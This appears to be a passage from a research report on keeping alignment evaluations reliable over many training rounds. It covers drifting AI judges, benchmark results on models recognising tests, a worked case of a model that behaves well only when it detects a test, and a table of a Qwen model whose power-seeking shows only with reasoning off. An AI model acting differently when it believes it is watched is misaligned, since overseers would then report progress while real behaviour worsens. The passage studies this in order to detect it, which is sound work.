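Separating degradation from slower progress requires measurements that stay reliable for many rounds. If an AI judge changes during training, an apparent change in the model may be a change in the judge. Gong and colleagues recommend saving old versions of the model and scoring them again with each new judge. Suppose the old judge finds errors in 5% of the first model's answers, while the new judge finds errors in 8% of the first model's answers and 7% of the tenth model's. The tenth model is better, although comparing 5% with 7% would suggest degradation. Human panels need the same check, because their standards can change too.

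Kaplan argues that a judge's constant biases mostly cancel out in comparisons between versions, so the judge doesn't have to be perfect or as capable as the model. The exception is a change that falls entirely within the judge's blind spot. This exception is serious here because training against one judge tends to push errors into its blind spots, as in the earlier model of a biased detector.

A model may also recognise the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked which was which. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of three companies' model families. Because the models were asked directly, these scores don't show how often a model considers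 whether it is being tested when nobody asks, or whether it then behaves differently.

Some models say, unprompted, that they suspect they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from voicing this suspicion 20% of the time to 80% during training. In the worst case, a model would behave perfectly whenever it recognised a test. If its real error rate stayed at 5% while recognition rose from 20% to 80%, the measured rate would fall from 4% to 1%. If the real rate doubled to 10% over the same period, the measured rate would still fall to 2%, and researchers would report progress while alignment was getting worse.

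Current evidence doesn't show that this worst case is common. Kaplan's test questions looked artificial, but measured drift was no lower on the most artificial ones. Kaplan also cites work finding that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do. However, researchers have trained a model to act differently when it recognises a test, so the behaviour is possible.

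Kaplan found another way a test can miss a change. The table shows how much less often Qwen declined chances to gain resources or influence than the version trained only on correct advice. The last column shows how far the internal power-seeking reading had moved towards its value after fully harmful training.

| Harmful share of training | Drop with reasoning on | Drop with reasoning off | Internal reading |
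|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points | 20% |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points | 49% |
| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points | 71% |
| 90% | 8.7 points | 36.1 points | 94% |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points | 100% |

With reasoning on, the model looked almost unaffected until harmful answers made up 90% of its training data. Its reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so it didn't seem to be concealing misalignment. Kaplan suggests that reasoning may restore the effects of earlier safety training, or that training on answers without reasoning mainly changed how the model answers directly. Either way, if a company tested the model with reasoning on and then switched it off to save money, the system would behave very differently from the one it tested. These models were small and the harmful data was deliberate, so larger systems may behave differently. The panel should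 judge each version with reasoning on and off, in long agent tasks as well as conversations.

Researchers could use internal readings to detect when behavioural tests stop working. In Kaplan's experiment, the readings rose steadily while the answers with reasoning on barely changed. Researchers have also found internal signals associated with being tested, and can sometimes make a model act as it would in real use by altering them. They could test every version with these signals intact and then suppressed. If the gap between the two error rates grew from round to round, the ordinary tests would be becoming less reliable. However, changing only the random starting values between two training runs shifted the internal readings by up to about 20% of the full shift, so a single reading is weak evidence. The readings could also stop working if developers trained models to score well on them.

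Outside evaluators can keep their tests secret from the developer and the training process, and add new tests while repeating some old ones. They can also refuse to give a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. But outside evaluators usually can't see inside a company's models, so they can't check whether a model did well because it behaves well or because it recognised the test. To run the proposed experiment on a leading system, they would need access to its saved versions, internal readings and samples of real use.
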